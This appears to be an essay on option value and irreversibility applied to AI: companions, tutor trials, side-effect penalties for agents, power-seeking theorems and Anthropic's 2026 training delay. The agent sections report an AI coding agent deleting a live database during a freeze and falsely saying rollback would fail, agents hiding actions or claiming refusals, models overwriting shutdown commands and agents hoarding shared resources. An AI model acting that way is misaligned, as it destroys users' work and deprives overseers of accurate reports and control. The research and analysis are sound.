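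*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews evidence that AI companions temporarily relieve loneliness, more than watching YouTube does and about as much as talking to a stranger does. In another experiment it describes, texting daily with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot did, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

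The harm therefore depends partly on what the chatbot replaces. Someone alone at three in the morning gives up little by talking to one, but someone who keeps cancelling dinner with friends to do so may eventually lose those friends. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of AI companions to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. The link could also arise because people with less company seek out chatbots. A four-week trial is too short to show whether friendships lapse.

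### Why AI tutors help some students and not others

Trials of AI tutors have produced conflicting results. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. PsyPost reports that the pupils practised maths in four 90-minute sessions, using either books and notes, a standard chatbot, or a chatbot with safeguards to protect learning. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes an eight-week trial with 1,763 younger pupils in Sierra Leone. For *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (2026), Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors at a large US university would offer their students an AI assistant.

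| Trial | How students could use AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, standard chatbot | To get help with practice problems | Grades 17% below the control group's once access ended |
| Bastani and colleagues, with safeguards | To get help designed to protect learning | Most of the harm disappeared |
| Google | In pairs, during lessons that a teacher planned and led | Maths scores 0.26 SD higher |
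| Liu and colleagues | Whenever they liked, usually for direct answers | Final grades 0.29 SD lower, or 0.37 SD within the same course |

A gain of 0.26 SD would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

In Turkey, pupils with the standard chatbot used it as a "crutch" and did worse when it was taken away. In Sierra Leone, teachers set the aims and the opening questions, pupils worked through them with the AI, and the class then discussed what it had learned. These sessions replaced half of the ordinary maths lessons, so the trial compared two uses of the same hours. Pupils mainly sought direct answers in only 5 per cent of conversations, and the AI gave direct solutions in 2 per cent of its messages. At the US university, 74 per cent of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 11 per cent were for practice or test preparation.

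Students' use of the AI cannot fully explain the US result, because few of them used it at all. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15 per cent of those with access ever tried it, and about 40 per cent of these had just one session. If the AI harmed only its users, each would have had to lose nearly two SDs to lower the overall average by 0.29, which is hard to believe. Perhaps offering an official assistant changed how instructors taught, or made students feel freer to use other chatbots. The two groups of instructors may also have differed by chance. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutoring itself lowers grades.

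Restricting access to AI tutors does not always help, either. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor while they prepared for an exam. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, a summary of the study, reports a gain of 0.23 SD, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read on their own first. The students' pay depended on the exam, which may have given them more reason to learn than a homework deadline would.

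More recent trials suggest that teachers and students matter as much as the software. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 SD on tests that students typically took in person with pen and paper. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor that coaches pupils instead of giving them answers. Khanmigo raised maths scores by only 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, about as much as the same practice software does without AI. The typical pupil sent it a message on a third of the days they practised.

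### Missed lessons and school years

A pupil who misses a topic can usually learn it later, but the time needed to catch up may grow. Suppose a pupil lets a chatbot do the homework on fractions and would need 20 hours of practice to catch up. If the teacher notices within a month, the pupil has 20 hours to make up. If nobody notices for two years, and the pupil meanwhile learns nothing from 100 hours of algebra lessons that rely on fractions, that rises to 120 hours. By then the class has moved on, and the pupil may never catch up. Regular tests without AI would make such losses easier to reverse, because teachers would find them sooner.

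Children may also form habits more easily than adults and be less aware of their own lack of self-control, but the experiments cannot show this because they included only adults. Participants in *Digital Addiction* were 34 on average. Allcott and colleagues add that young people may also gain more from social media. Riley (2026) argues in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* that teenagers willingly hand their thinking to AI and learn less, while adults seem unwilling to stop them.

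Schools may have reason to use AI tutors before the evidence is clear. A school year passes whether or not pupils use AI, so a school that delays a good tutor for three years denies three years of pupils its benefits. That loss is as permanent as the harm from a bad tutor. As in the choice between coal and clean power, both acting and waiting involve losses that nobody can fully recover.

In Sierra Leone, pupils who were already strong at maths gained the most. The estimates imply a gain of only about 0.06 SD for a pupil who started one SD below average, so a school that mainly wants to help struggling pupils loses less by waiting.

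Unlike someone deciding whether to build a dam, a school can try an AI tutor in some classrooms first. Other schools can learn from the results without putting their own pupils at risk. Schools can also reverse many rules quickly. At least 37 US states had restricted phones in schools by May 2026, and a school can lift such a restriction if it does not help.

### Benefits to people who choose these products

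Many people are content with the time they spend on their phones. In *Digital Addiction*, about 42 per cent of participants did not want to change it, and only 19 per cent thought their phones made their lives worse. In the paper's model, self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22 per cent of participants. Participants who were paid to cut back reported that their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. They concentrated better, but their happiness, anxiety and depression did not clearly change.

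Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year. Studies they cite put the benefits of a single platform at $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year, so people can spend too long on a product and still be better off for having it.

Those benefits partly reflect what people would lose by leaving while everyone else stayed. Allcott and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bursztyn and colleagues in which social media's overall effect on welfare turned negative once it included the harm to non-users. A teenager may want an app mainly because all their friends have it, yet prefer that nobody did. The American campaign Wait Until 8th asks parents to pledge not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The pledge takes effect only when at least 10 families from the same school grade have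 signed it, so no child has to wait alone.

### Options people would pay to lose

Participants in *Digital Addiction* were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the time limits, and so have fewer options, for another three weeks. The two-period model doesn't account for this, because it assumes people can always ignore an extra option, so having one never makes them worse off.

An example shows how this can be rational. Suppose that opening an app in the evening is worth $1 if a friend has posted news and costs $2 in wasted time if not, and that the two are equally likely. A notification tells the user whether there is news. Someone with perfect self-control opens the app only when there is, for an average gain of 50 cents an evening. Blocking the app would yield nothing, so the chance to learn before choosing has a QOV of 50 cents. Suppose instead that temptation makes opening the app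 feel $3 more attractive in the moment. The user then opens it every evening and loses 50 cents on average. Blocking the app is now better than keeping the option to open it, even though the notification is as informative as before.

The calculation still assumes that the user's judgement before the evening begins is the right one. This is harder to defend when use changes what people want. Suppose someone new to AI companions values an evening with friends at 6 and an evening with a chatbot at 4. After a year of daily chats, the same person values them at 5 and 7. Taking up the chatbot was a mistake by the earlier preferences but a success by the later ones, and waiting for better information about the chatbot will not settle which should count.

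The two-period model can include habits because it allows second-period welfare to depend on the first choice. But to calculate quasi-option value, one must compare a person's welfare with and without the habit. People's choices show what they want given their present habits, not whether they would be better off with different ones. Allcott and colleagues allow a habit to affect well-being directly, for better or worse, but their data cannot separate this effect from other influences on use.

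They rely instead on what people say in advance that they want. That is reasonable for adults who know an app well and want to use it less, but it works less well for adolescents, who may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them. A school trying out a tutor can avoid some of this difficulty by deciding beforehand which skills it will test. Companionship has no comparable test. Someone who comes to prefer a chatbot to their friends may have discovered what suits them or lost the taste for human company, and asking how satisfied they are would not show which had happened.

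## AI agents that preserve options for others or for themselves

In July 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on all changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the agent, which was made by the software company Replit. The agent told him that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved version, would not work. The rollback did work, as Lemkin wrote in posts that LatestLY reproduces. Replit's guide already described a rollback that covered databases, according to The Stack.

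The deletion was reversible only because the platform had kept an earlier version, and believing the agent could have kept Lemkin from using it. Replit's chief executive then announced better rollbacks, automatic separation of test and live databases, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Other losses are harder to repair. In October 2026 an agent reportedly erased the finished edit of a television season, and months of work with it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Backups don't help once an action has affected other people. Li gives the example of a single keystroke that executes a $500 million trade.

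AI agents carry out tasks in many steps using software tools, so they make some irreversible choices that a person would otherwise make. Since about 2018, researchers have tried to design agents to keep later options open. But an agent can also keep its own options open by taking things that people need.

### Penalties for closing off options

Designers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns to maximise a numerical reward. A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room loses no reward if it breaks a vase in its path, and no designer can list every object it should avoid breaking. One early remedy rewarded agents for staying able to return to their starting state. This works badly when the task itself is irreversible. Once an agent has broken eggs for an omelette, it can't return to its starting state, so breaking vases as well doesn't reduce its reward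 any further.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty that grows with the number of possibilities the agent closes off. It compares the current state, c, with a baseline state, b, such as the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing:

(1/n) × Σ max(R(b, s) − R(c, s), 0)

The sum covers all n possible states s. R(c, s) measures how easily the agent can reach s from c. It is 1 if the agent is already there, lower if it needs more steps, and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability, ignoring gains. The agent maximises its task reward minus β times this penalty, so a higher β makes it more cautious.

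Suppose an agent can permanently delete any of ten files, and the number of steps doesn't matter. With all ten files intact, it can reach 1,024 combinations of kept and deleted files. Deleting one file halves that number, so the penalty is 1/2. Deleting two leaves a quarter of the combinations, so the penalty is 3/4.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalty in grid worlds, which are simulated rooms divided into squares. In one, the agent had to push a box out of its way. The shortest route left the box stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer one left it movable. The agent could not return to the exact starting state after either route, so agents penalised only for losing that state took the shorter one, whereas agents with the relative reachability penalty took the longer one.

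The choice of baseline caused more trouble. Each of the three obvious candidates can encourage strange behaviour:

| Baseline | Situation | What the penalty can encourage |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | A diner is about to eat sushi from a moving belt | Taking the sushi away, because eating it is irreversible |
| The state if the agent had never acted | The agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt | Saving the vase, then putting it back so that it breaks |
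| The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent opens a door to go out, and wind will knock over a vase unless it closes the door | Leaving the door open, because the broken vase is now the expected outcome |

The first two problems appeared in the 2018 experiments. The third comes from a later theoretical example and persists even when the agent looks ahead to the delayed effects of each action.

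### Random goals and future tasks

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced reachable states with a set of auxiliary goals. Let Qᵢ(a) be the most reward the agent could expect for goal i after taking action a, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus

λ × Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(∅).

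If two goals are worth 10 each when the agent does nothing, an action that changes their values to 4 and 13 Lowers one by 6 and raises the other by 3. These changes add up to 9, out of a total of 20. With λ at 0.67, the penalty is about 0.30, so an agent that earns a reward of 1 for its task would still take the action.

The formula penalises gains as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. If the agent expects its designers to switch it off, disabling the switch raises its ability to pursue nearly every goal. In five grid worlds, the full method avoided every unwanted side effect, including disabling the off-switch. A version that penalised only losses disabled the switch, as did relative reachability and a version of the full method that had no model of its surroundings with which to foresee delayed effects.

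These tests used random auxiliary goals, and as few as five were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that being able to pursue one goal usually goes with being able to pursue others, so an agent can protect the right goal without knowing what it is. But when λ was above 1, agents never finished a task that ended the session, because finishing also ended their ability to pursue everything else. Krakovna and colleagues add that penalising gains can make it harder for an agent to bring about desirable changes.

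A third method gives the agent a bonus for future tasks. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reasoned that a broken vase matters because someone may later want flowers in it. Their bonus is

β × D × Σ F(i)Vᵢ(c),

where F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, and Vᵢ(c) is how well the agent could do that task from its current state. D is 1 when the present task ends and smaller before that. F treats every possible end state as an equally likely task.

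The bonus alone gives an agent a reason to take the diner's sushi, because future tasks might involve sushi. Krakovna and colleagues therefore gave credit only for tasks that would also have been possible if the agent had done nothing. The table shows the average number of unwanted actions per session. In the last test, the agent could push two boxes into positions from which it could not recover them.

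| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box stuck | Two boxes stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes. The neural network could handle three, but it left about one box stuck per session. Since the exact method fails on a puzzle this small, it has no prospect of working on a company's computer system.

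### What the penalties leave out

The future-task bonus resembles the full value of waiting in the two-period model, because it averages the best the agent can do across possible next tasks, assuming the agent will know exactly which one it faces. It does not separate out the quasi-option value (QOV), the part that comes from learning.

The methods also don't account for how much each option is worth. Suppose one of the ten files is a customer database that has an even chance of being needed and would then be worth $1 million, and another is a temporary file that nobody will open again. Deleting the database loses $500,000 on average and deleting the temporary file loses nothing, yet relative reachability penalises both by 1/2. It would also penalise deleting a spare copy by 1/2, although drug research suggests that one of many substitutes is worth little. Krakovna and colleagues suggested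 in 2018 that designers could use human feedback to weight states by their value. That would help, but designers would then have to do some of the work the penalty was meant to save them.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli came closest to the economists' problem in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022). Their agent starts with an imperfect objective and learns the true one later. They prove that the agent's best policy trades off reward under the first objective against the ability to carry out a range of future tasks. The agent's caution then follows from what it expects to learn, rather than from an arbitrary term added to its reward. A designer still has to specify which objectives are likely and when the agent will learn the right one.

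### Checking whether an action can be undone

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) concluded that the baseline, the measure of change and the strength of the penalty were all hard to choose in practice. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses the strength of the penalty, λ. It extends attainable utility preservation to other ways of scoring an action and adjusts λ while the agent runs, which gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

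Most recent work on language-model agents uses the more direct approach of checking each action before or after the agent takes it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts actions into classes by how reversible they are. *POLAR* (2026) gives each action a score. An action that another action can exactly reverse gets full credit. One that the agent can only compensate for gets full credit minus the loss, so cancelling a booking for a 90 per cent refund would get 0.9 of full credit. An action that uses something up for good, or affects the world outside the system, scores zero. The refund corresponds to the resale value of the clean power plant.

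Such checks can prevent a lot of damage. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested how two models responded when users falsely accused them of mistakes. Without safeguards, the measured rate of over-correction, meaning damage to work that was already right, was about 42 per cent. Blocking irreversible actions until the agent cited checkable evidence or the user confirmed a second time cut the rate to about 12 per cent. A written rule requiring evidence, without a block, cut it to 13 per cent. The block protected the work better than it corrected the agents' judgement, since agents falsely admitted mistakes more often with the block than with the written rule.

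It is sensible for an agent to treat reversible and irreversible actions differently, but its user also needs to know what it did. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents whose tools showed them only part of the relevant information. In one version of the test, four of 13 agents acted more often when the action was reversible, by 21 to 44 percentage points. In another version, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user no more than half the time. Users can't reverse a mistake in time if they don't know about it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a worse failure, in which agents take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused.

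Asking the user first is often the easiest way to learn, but agents do not reliably do so. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), none of the trained versions learned to ask which contact a user meant when the request was ambiguous. Agents that look for the answer themselves can lose options. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) studies cases in which reading something removes a choice, such as when a shop accepts returned software only if nobody has viewed the licence key. An agent that opens the key to check whether it is the right one learns something useful but loses the refund. This violates the two-period model's assumption that news arrives without using up the option.

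### Ten servers and an uncertain need

Even an agent that destroys nothing can keep resources from other people. Suppose an agent shares ten servers with other users, and next week it will need either two or eight, with equal odds. Each server it needs is worth 1 to it, and the rest are worth nothing to it.

If nobody else can take the servers in the meantime, the agent should wait until it learns how many it needs and then take that many, for an average of 5. Taking eight now would bring the same 5, minus any cost of holding them.

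Now suppose the servers are under open access and other users will take whatever the agent leaves. Taking two servers gives the agent a value of 2, while taking eight gives it either 2 or 8, an average of 5. The six extra servers are therefore worth 3 to the agent on average, even though there is an even chance that it will not use them.

If the chance that others will take the servers is q, waiting loses 3q of value on average. If holding six extra servers for a week costs 0.6, the agent gains by taking them whenever q is above 20 per cent. The agent doesn't have to want power for this to be true. It only has to be unsure how many servers its task needs and face a moderate risk of finding them gone. An agent that knew it needed only two would have no reason to take more, so a clearer task reduces the incentive to hoard.

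The loss to everyone else depends on how much they value the servers. The table assumes each server is worth 0.8 to them and counts only next week's use.

| Arrangement | Value to the agent | Value to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes two | 2 | 6.4 | 8.4 |
| The agent takes eight | 5 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| Six servers stay unassigned until the agent knows its need | 5 | 4.0 | 9.0 |

The agent's best choice under open access produces the lowest total. Holding six servers in a common reserve produces the highest, because they go to whoever values them more once the need is known. An agent could still exaggerate its need, but charging it 0.8 per server when it takes them from the reserve would remove the reason to do so, because it would pay for eight only if it needed eight.

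The side-effect penalties would not reliably protect the other users. Relative reachability penalises only losses in what the agent itself can bring about. An agent that takes eight servers can still hand them over later, so it incurs no penalty. Attainable utility preservation would penalise the agent for gaining abilities, which gives the other users some protection, but it also leaves out what they can do. A designer who wants to protect those users' options has to measure those options directly.

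### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The best-known formal work on agents that keep their own options open is by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If R is a reward function, V(s) the most discounted reward available from state s, and γ the discount factor, then

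Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, and the factor in front keeps the result on the scale of one period's reward. Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state for ever has a power of 1/2. An agent that can move at once to either of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. With nine states to choose from, its power is 9/10.

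The proof rests on symmetry. Suppose shutting down leads to one final state, while staying on lets the agent settle in any of nine others. Among all the ways to assign ten different rewards to these ten states, one to each, a tenth put the highest reward on the shutdown state. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward therefore avoids shutdown in the other nine tenths. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for environments in which one choice offers a copy of everything the other offers, and more.

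By the same reasoning, for most goals it is best not to smash a vase straight away, because an agent has more options while the vase is intact. One theorem can explain both the care for objects that Krakovna and colleagues wanted and the avoidance of shutdown that worries safety researchers.

This is not quasi-option value, because each agent in the theorem knows its reward function from the start. Only the observer is unsure what the agent's goal is. The agent with ten servers, by contrast, is unsure of its own needs and would take fewer servers if it knew more.

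The theorem also assumes that the agent's policy is optimal, the environment has a finite number of states and the agent can see which one it is in. "Most" goals means most ways of rearranging the rewards, each counted equally, whereas designers try to choose good goals. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. In the server example, this happens because the servers are scarce and other users might take them, but the theorem includes neither condition.

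Philosophers have questioned how much follows from the theorems. Dmitri Gallow has argued for what he calls instrumental divergence, which *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) summarises as the objection that agents with different goals may well pursue different means. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for an existential threat needs a much stronger claim than the theorems establish. An agent can avoid a dead end without coming close to disempowering humanity. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but notes that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. Ten servers give more power than two, but whether they give more than a large budget depends on the task. Tarsney thinks the idea predicts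 more about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

Turner has become more cautious. On his website, TurnTrout, he calls the focus on optimal policies "misleading as an alignment frame" and recommends a later paper that he thinks could apply to realistic training. His criticism seems right, because trained agents are rarely optimal and what they learn depends on the rewards their developers use. The theorem shows why keeping options open is useful for many goals, but it can't be used to predict how often a trained agent will do so.

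### Evidence from trained agents

Experiments have mostly looked for attempts to escape control. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review, describes one in which models were told to shut down while solving a series of maths problems. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. The theorem would lead one to expect this, but a simpler explanation is that the models were trying to finish the maths.

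*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* examines the language model OLMo-3 at several stages of training. A second model scores OLMo-3's answers for signs of reasoning about actions such as evading shutdown or running copies of itself. According to the paper, a high score would not show that OLMo-3 has such a goal, or that it would behave the same way in other settings. It is also easier for a model to produce such reasoning in a test than to act on it.

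Research on unnecessary access is closer to the server example. *Seen Is Set in Stone* cites evidence that agents call tools they do not need. It also cites privacy tests that penalise agents for opening data or using permissions beyond what the task requires. But an agent may take more than it needs through carelessness, without keeping anything for later.

An experiment could distinguish an agent that is protecting its options from a careless one by varying how uncertain the agent is about its needs and how likely others are to take what it leaves. An agent protecting its options should take more servers when either increases. Once it learns that it needs only two, it should return the surplus if holding it costs anything. A careless agent would take about the same number every time.

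## Anthropic's delayed training run and the value of slowing down

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend, and to protect its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. No incident prompted the delay, which Anthropic will extend if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

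In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues against stopping AI development. He thinks a halt is infeasible, would give up great benefits and might let authoritarian states build the technology first. But he wants companies to slow down enough to develop it safely. Economists who have modelled this trade-off disagree about slowing down, largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn whether a technology is harmful.

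### Six weeks or three days

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei writes that smaller-scale research continued and will make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. It has paused general release of new frontier models, the most capable kind, until its filters against misuse improve. After training each new frontier model, it will wait 14 days before using it in research on better models.

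*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how much such measures slow AI progress. The table shows the medians. Amodei recommends that the law require the longer wait.

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
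| A 14-day wait after every new model | AI fully automates AI research 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work 4 weeks later |
| A 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | The same two milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. Repeated waits have a larger effect because each model helps to build the next. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that even these effects are modest because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Their estimates come from the same group's model of AI progress, so they are not independent evidence.

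The estimate of two or three days matters most to people outside the company, who get only that much longer to prepare for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's security staff get at least six more weeks before there is a new model to steal. Once a thief has copied a model's weights, the company can no longer get rid of the model by deleting it, so better security protects against an irreversible loss.

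In the two-period model, this benefit is mostly simple option value (SOV), because the project's terms improve with time. Suppose a theft would do $10 billion of harm, and six weeks of work would reduce the probability of theft from 5 to 3 per cent. The work would prevent $200 million of expected harm, so the delay is worthwhile if it costs less than that. The delay also has quasi-option value (QOV) if Anthropic might discover something that changes its plans, such as a flaw in its alignment methods.

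Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, one reader asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

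### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each industry can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, which would damage the industries using it and leave some of them unable to switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but people become more optimistic with each year that passes without one.

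Suppose people think there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year. After 10 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 8 per cent, and after 20 years to about 3 per cent.

An industry should adopt the technology once its annual gain is greater than

μ × λ × η × L.

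Here μ is the current chance that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly chance of disaster if it is, η is the chance that the industry cannot switch back, and L is the loss it would then suffer. Suppose that two industries would each gain $10 million a year and have an even chance of being unable to switch back. An industry that could lose $500 million should adopt at once, because its expected loss is $5 million a year. An industry that could lose $2 billion should wait until μ falls to 10 per cent, which takes about eight years. (In the full model, the gains and losses also grow over time.)

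The best path is therefore gradual adoption, starting with the least dangerous uses and, under reasonable conditions, speeding up only when people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Private companies may move too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by industry or, if those are impractical, a temporary ban on the most dangerous uses.

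They also find that, beyond some date, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The Hells Canyon formula, b/(r − g), illustrates the second reason. An industry that adopts a year late misses only the first year's benefit. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, that is about 3 per cent of the total value if benefits grow by 2 per cent a year, but 1 per cent if they grow by 4 per cent.

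This second reason holds only if the technology improves whether or not anyone adopts it. That is a reasonable assumption for a school deciding whether to use a chatbot, but not for a company deciding whether to train one. If all developers stop for a year, every later benefit arrives a year late. At the same discount rate, that delay reduces the total value by about 5 per cent, however fast the benefits grow.

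The case for gradual adoption depends even more on the assumption that people learn at the same rate however widely they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption mostly for simplicity, and argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is fully in use.

### Learning by doing

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and assumes instead that harm shows up only in use. In his two-period model, society first chooses what share of AI's possible uses to adopt. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period equals that share, so society learns nothing if it adopts none.

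The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period, calculated from Gans's model. The calculation assumes that full use brings a benefit of 1 per period, harmful AI in full use also does damage of 3 per period, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Chance that AI is harmful | If nobody can learn | If people learn by using AI and can reverse adoption | If people learn by using AI but cannot reverse adoption |
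|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 45% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When society can reverse adoption, full use is worthwhile even at a 45 per cent chance of harm, because society risks only one bad period to find out whether AI is harmful. When adoption is irreversible, the effect of learning depends on how likely harm is. At a 30 per cent chance, learning is a reason to adopt less, because any harm people discover will continue in the uses they have already adopted. At 35 per cent, it is a reason to adopt more, because society would otherwise never find out that AI was safe.

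Gans's model makes learning by doing look more necessary than it often is, since companies can test an AI system before millions of people use it. But tests do not reveal everything. The effect of chatbots on friendships, for example, may become clear only after many people have used them for years.

Resource economists had this dispute first. Arrow and Fisher assumed in their argument for waiting that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Myrick Freeman objected in the 1980s that people learn some things only by developing it. A mining company cannot find out how much ore it can profitably extract if it leaves the hillside alone, so the prospect of learning can favour development. Hanemann answered in 1985 that this may be a reason to develop some of the land, but not necessarily all of it.

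### What a trial is worth

Traeger's project shows how much a small first step can be worth. The project costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal odds, and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose now that waiting alone reveals nothing, but a trial that costs c and earns nothing reveals the return before the second period.

| Plan | Expected value today |
|---|---|
| Commit fully now | 1 |
| Wait, then act without any news | 0.9 |
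| Run a trial, then act only if the return is 4 | 1.35 − c |

The trial is better than both alternatives if it costs less than 0.35, or 35 per cent of the cost of the full project. This limit equals the real option value in Traeger's original example, where the information arrived over time at no cost. If the decision maker could not commit to the full project now, the trial would be worth up to 0.45, which is the QOV.

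The result depends on a small trial revealing as much as a large one. Suppose instead that the decision maker builds a share s of the project now, earns that share of the return, and has only a chance s of learning the outcome before deciding on the rest. The plan's expected value is then

0.9 + 0.55s − 0.45s².

It is highest, at about 1.07, when s is 61 per cent. By then the decision maker has committed most of the money.

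The smaller-scale research that Anthropic continued could help find faults in the delayed model, but only those that small models share with large ones. If a fault appears only at full scale, smaller experiments may be falsely reassuring. The same research also helps Anthropic build more capable models, which is one reason the delay slows progress so little.

### A speed limit that follows the evidence

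*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. A company learns both from raising the level of a technology, which it can never lower again, and from the passage of time. It knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is more willing to take risks than society is because it bears less of the harm or keeps more of the gain.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an *adaptive speed limit* gives the regulator the best possible worst-case result. The limit sets a maximum level of the technology for each date, equal to the level the regulator would choose with its own information. The regulator allows more if the news is good and less if it is bad, and the company is free to go more slowly. The guarantee holds whatever extra information the company has and however much more risk it is willing to take than society is. If the technology has a finite number of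 levels, this is the only rule with that guarantee which the regulator would never later have reason to replace.

Suppose the next step would bring society a gain of 10 if the technology is safe and a loss of 20 if it isn't, while the company would gain 10 or lose only 5. Society should take the step if the chance of harm is below one third, but the company will take it whenever the chance is below two thirds. The regulator puts the chance at 25 per cent, so it allows the step.

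If the company has private evidence that the chance is 80 per cent, it stops, as society would want. A company this willing to take risks stops only when society would also want it to, so the regulator never needs to push it to go faster. But if the private evidence points to 50 per cent, the company goes ahead and society loses 5 on average. The limit guarantees society a result at least as good as if the regulator ran the project itself, but it cannot make up for what the regulator does not know. This supports another of Amodei's proposals, to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees.

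The result depends on the company being more eager to proceed than society is. A speed limit can't speed up a company that is too cautious, perhaps because it fears lawsuits more than it values the public's gains. The result also requires a regulator that can measure the level of the technology and enforce the limit. The model includes only one company.

An extension of Koh and Sanguanmoo's basic model fits Anthropic's stated reasons better. They let a harmful technology become safe over time, as researchers find remedies or governments pass laws, and assume that this happens no faster at higher levels of technology. Waiting is then valuable even without learning, and an adaptive speed limit is still the best rule.

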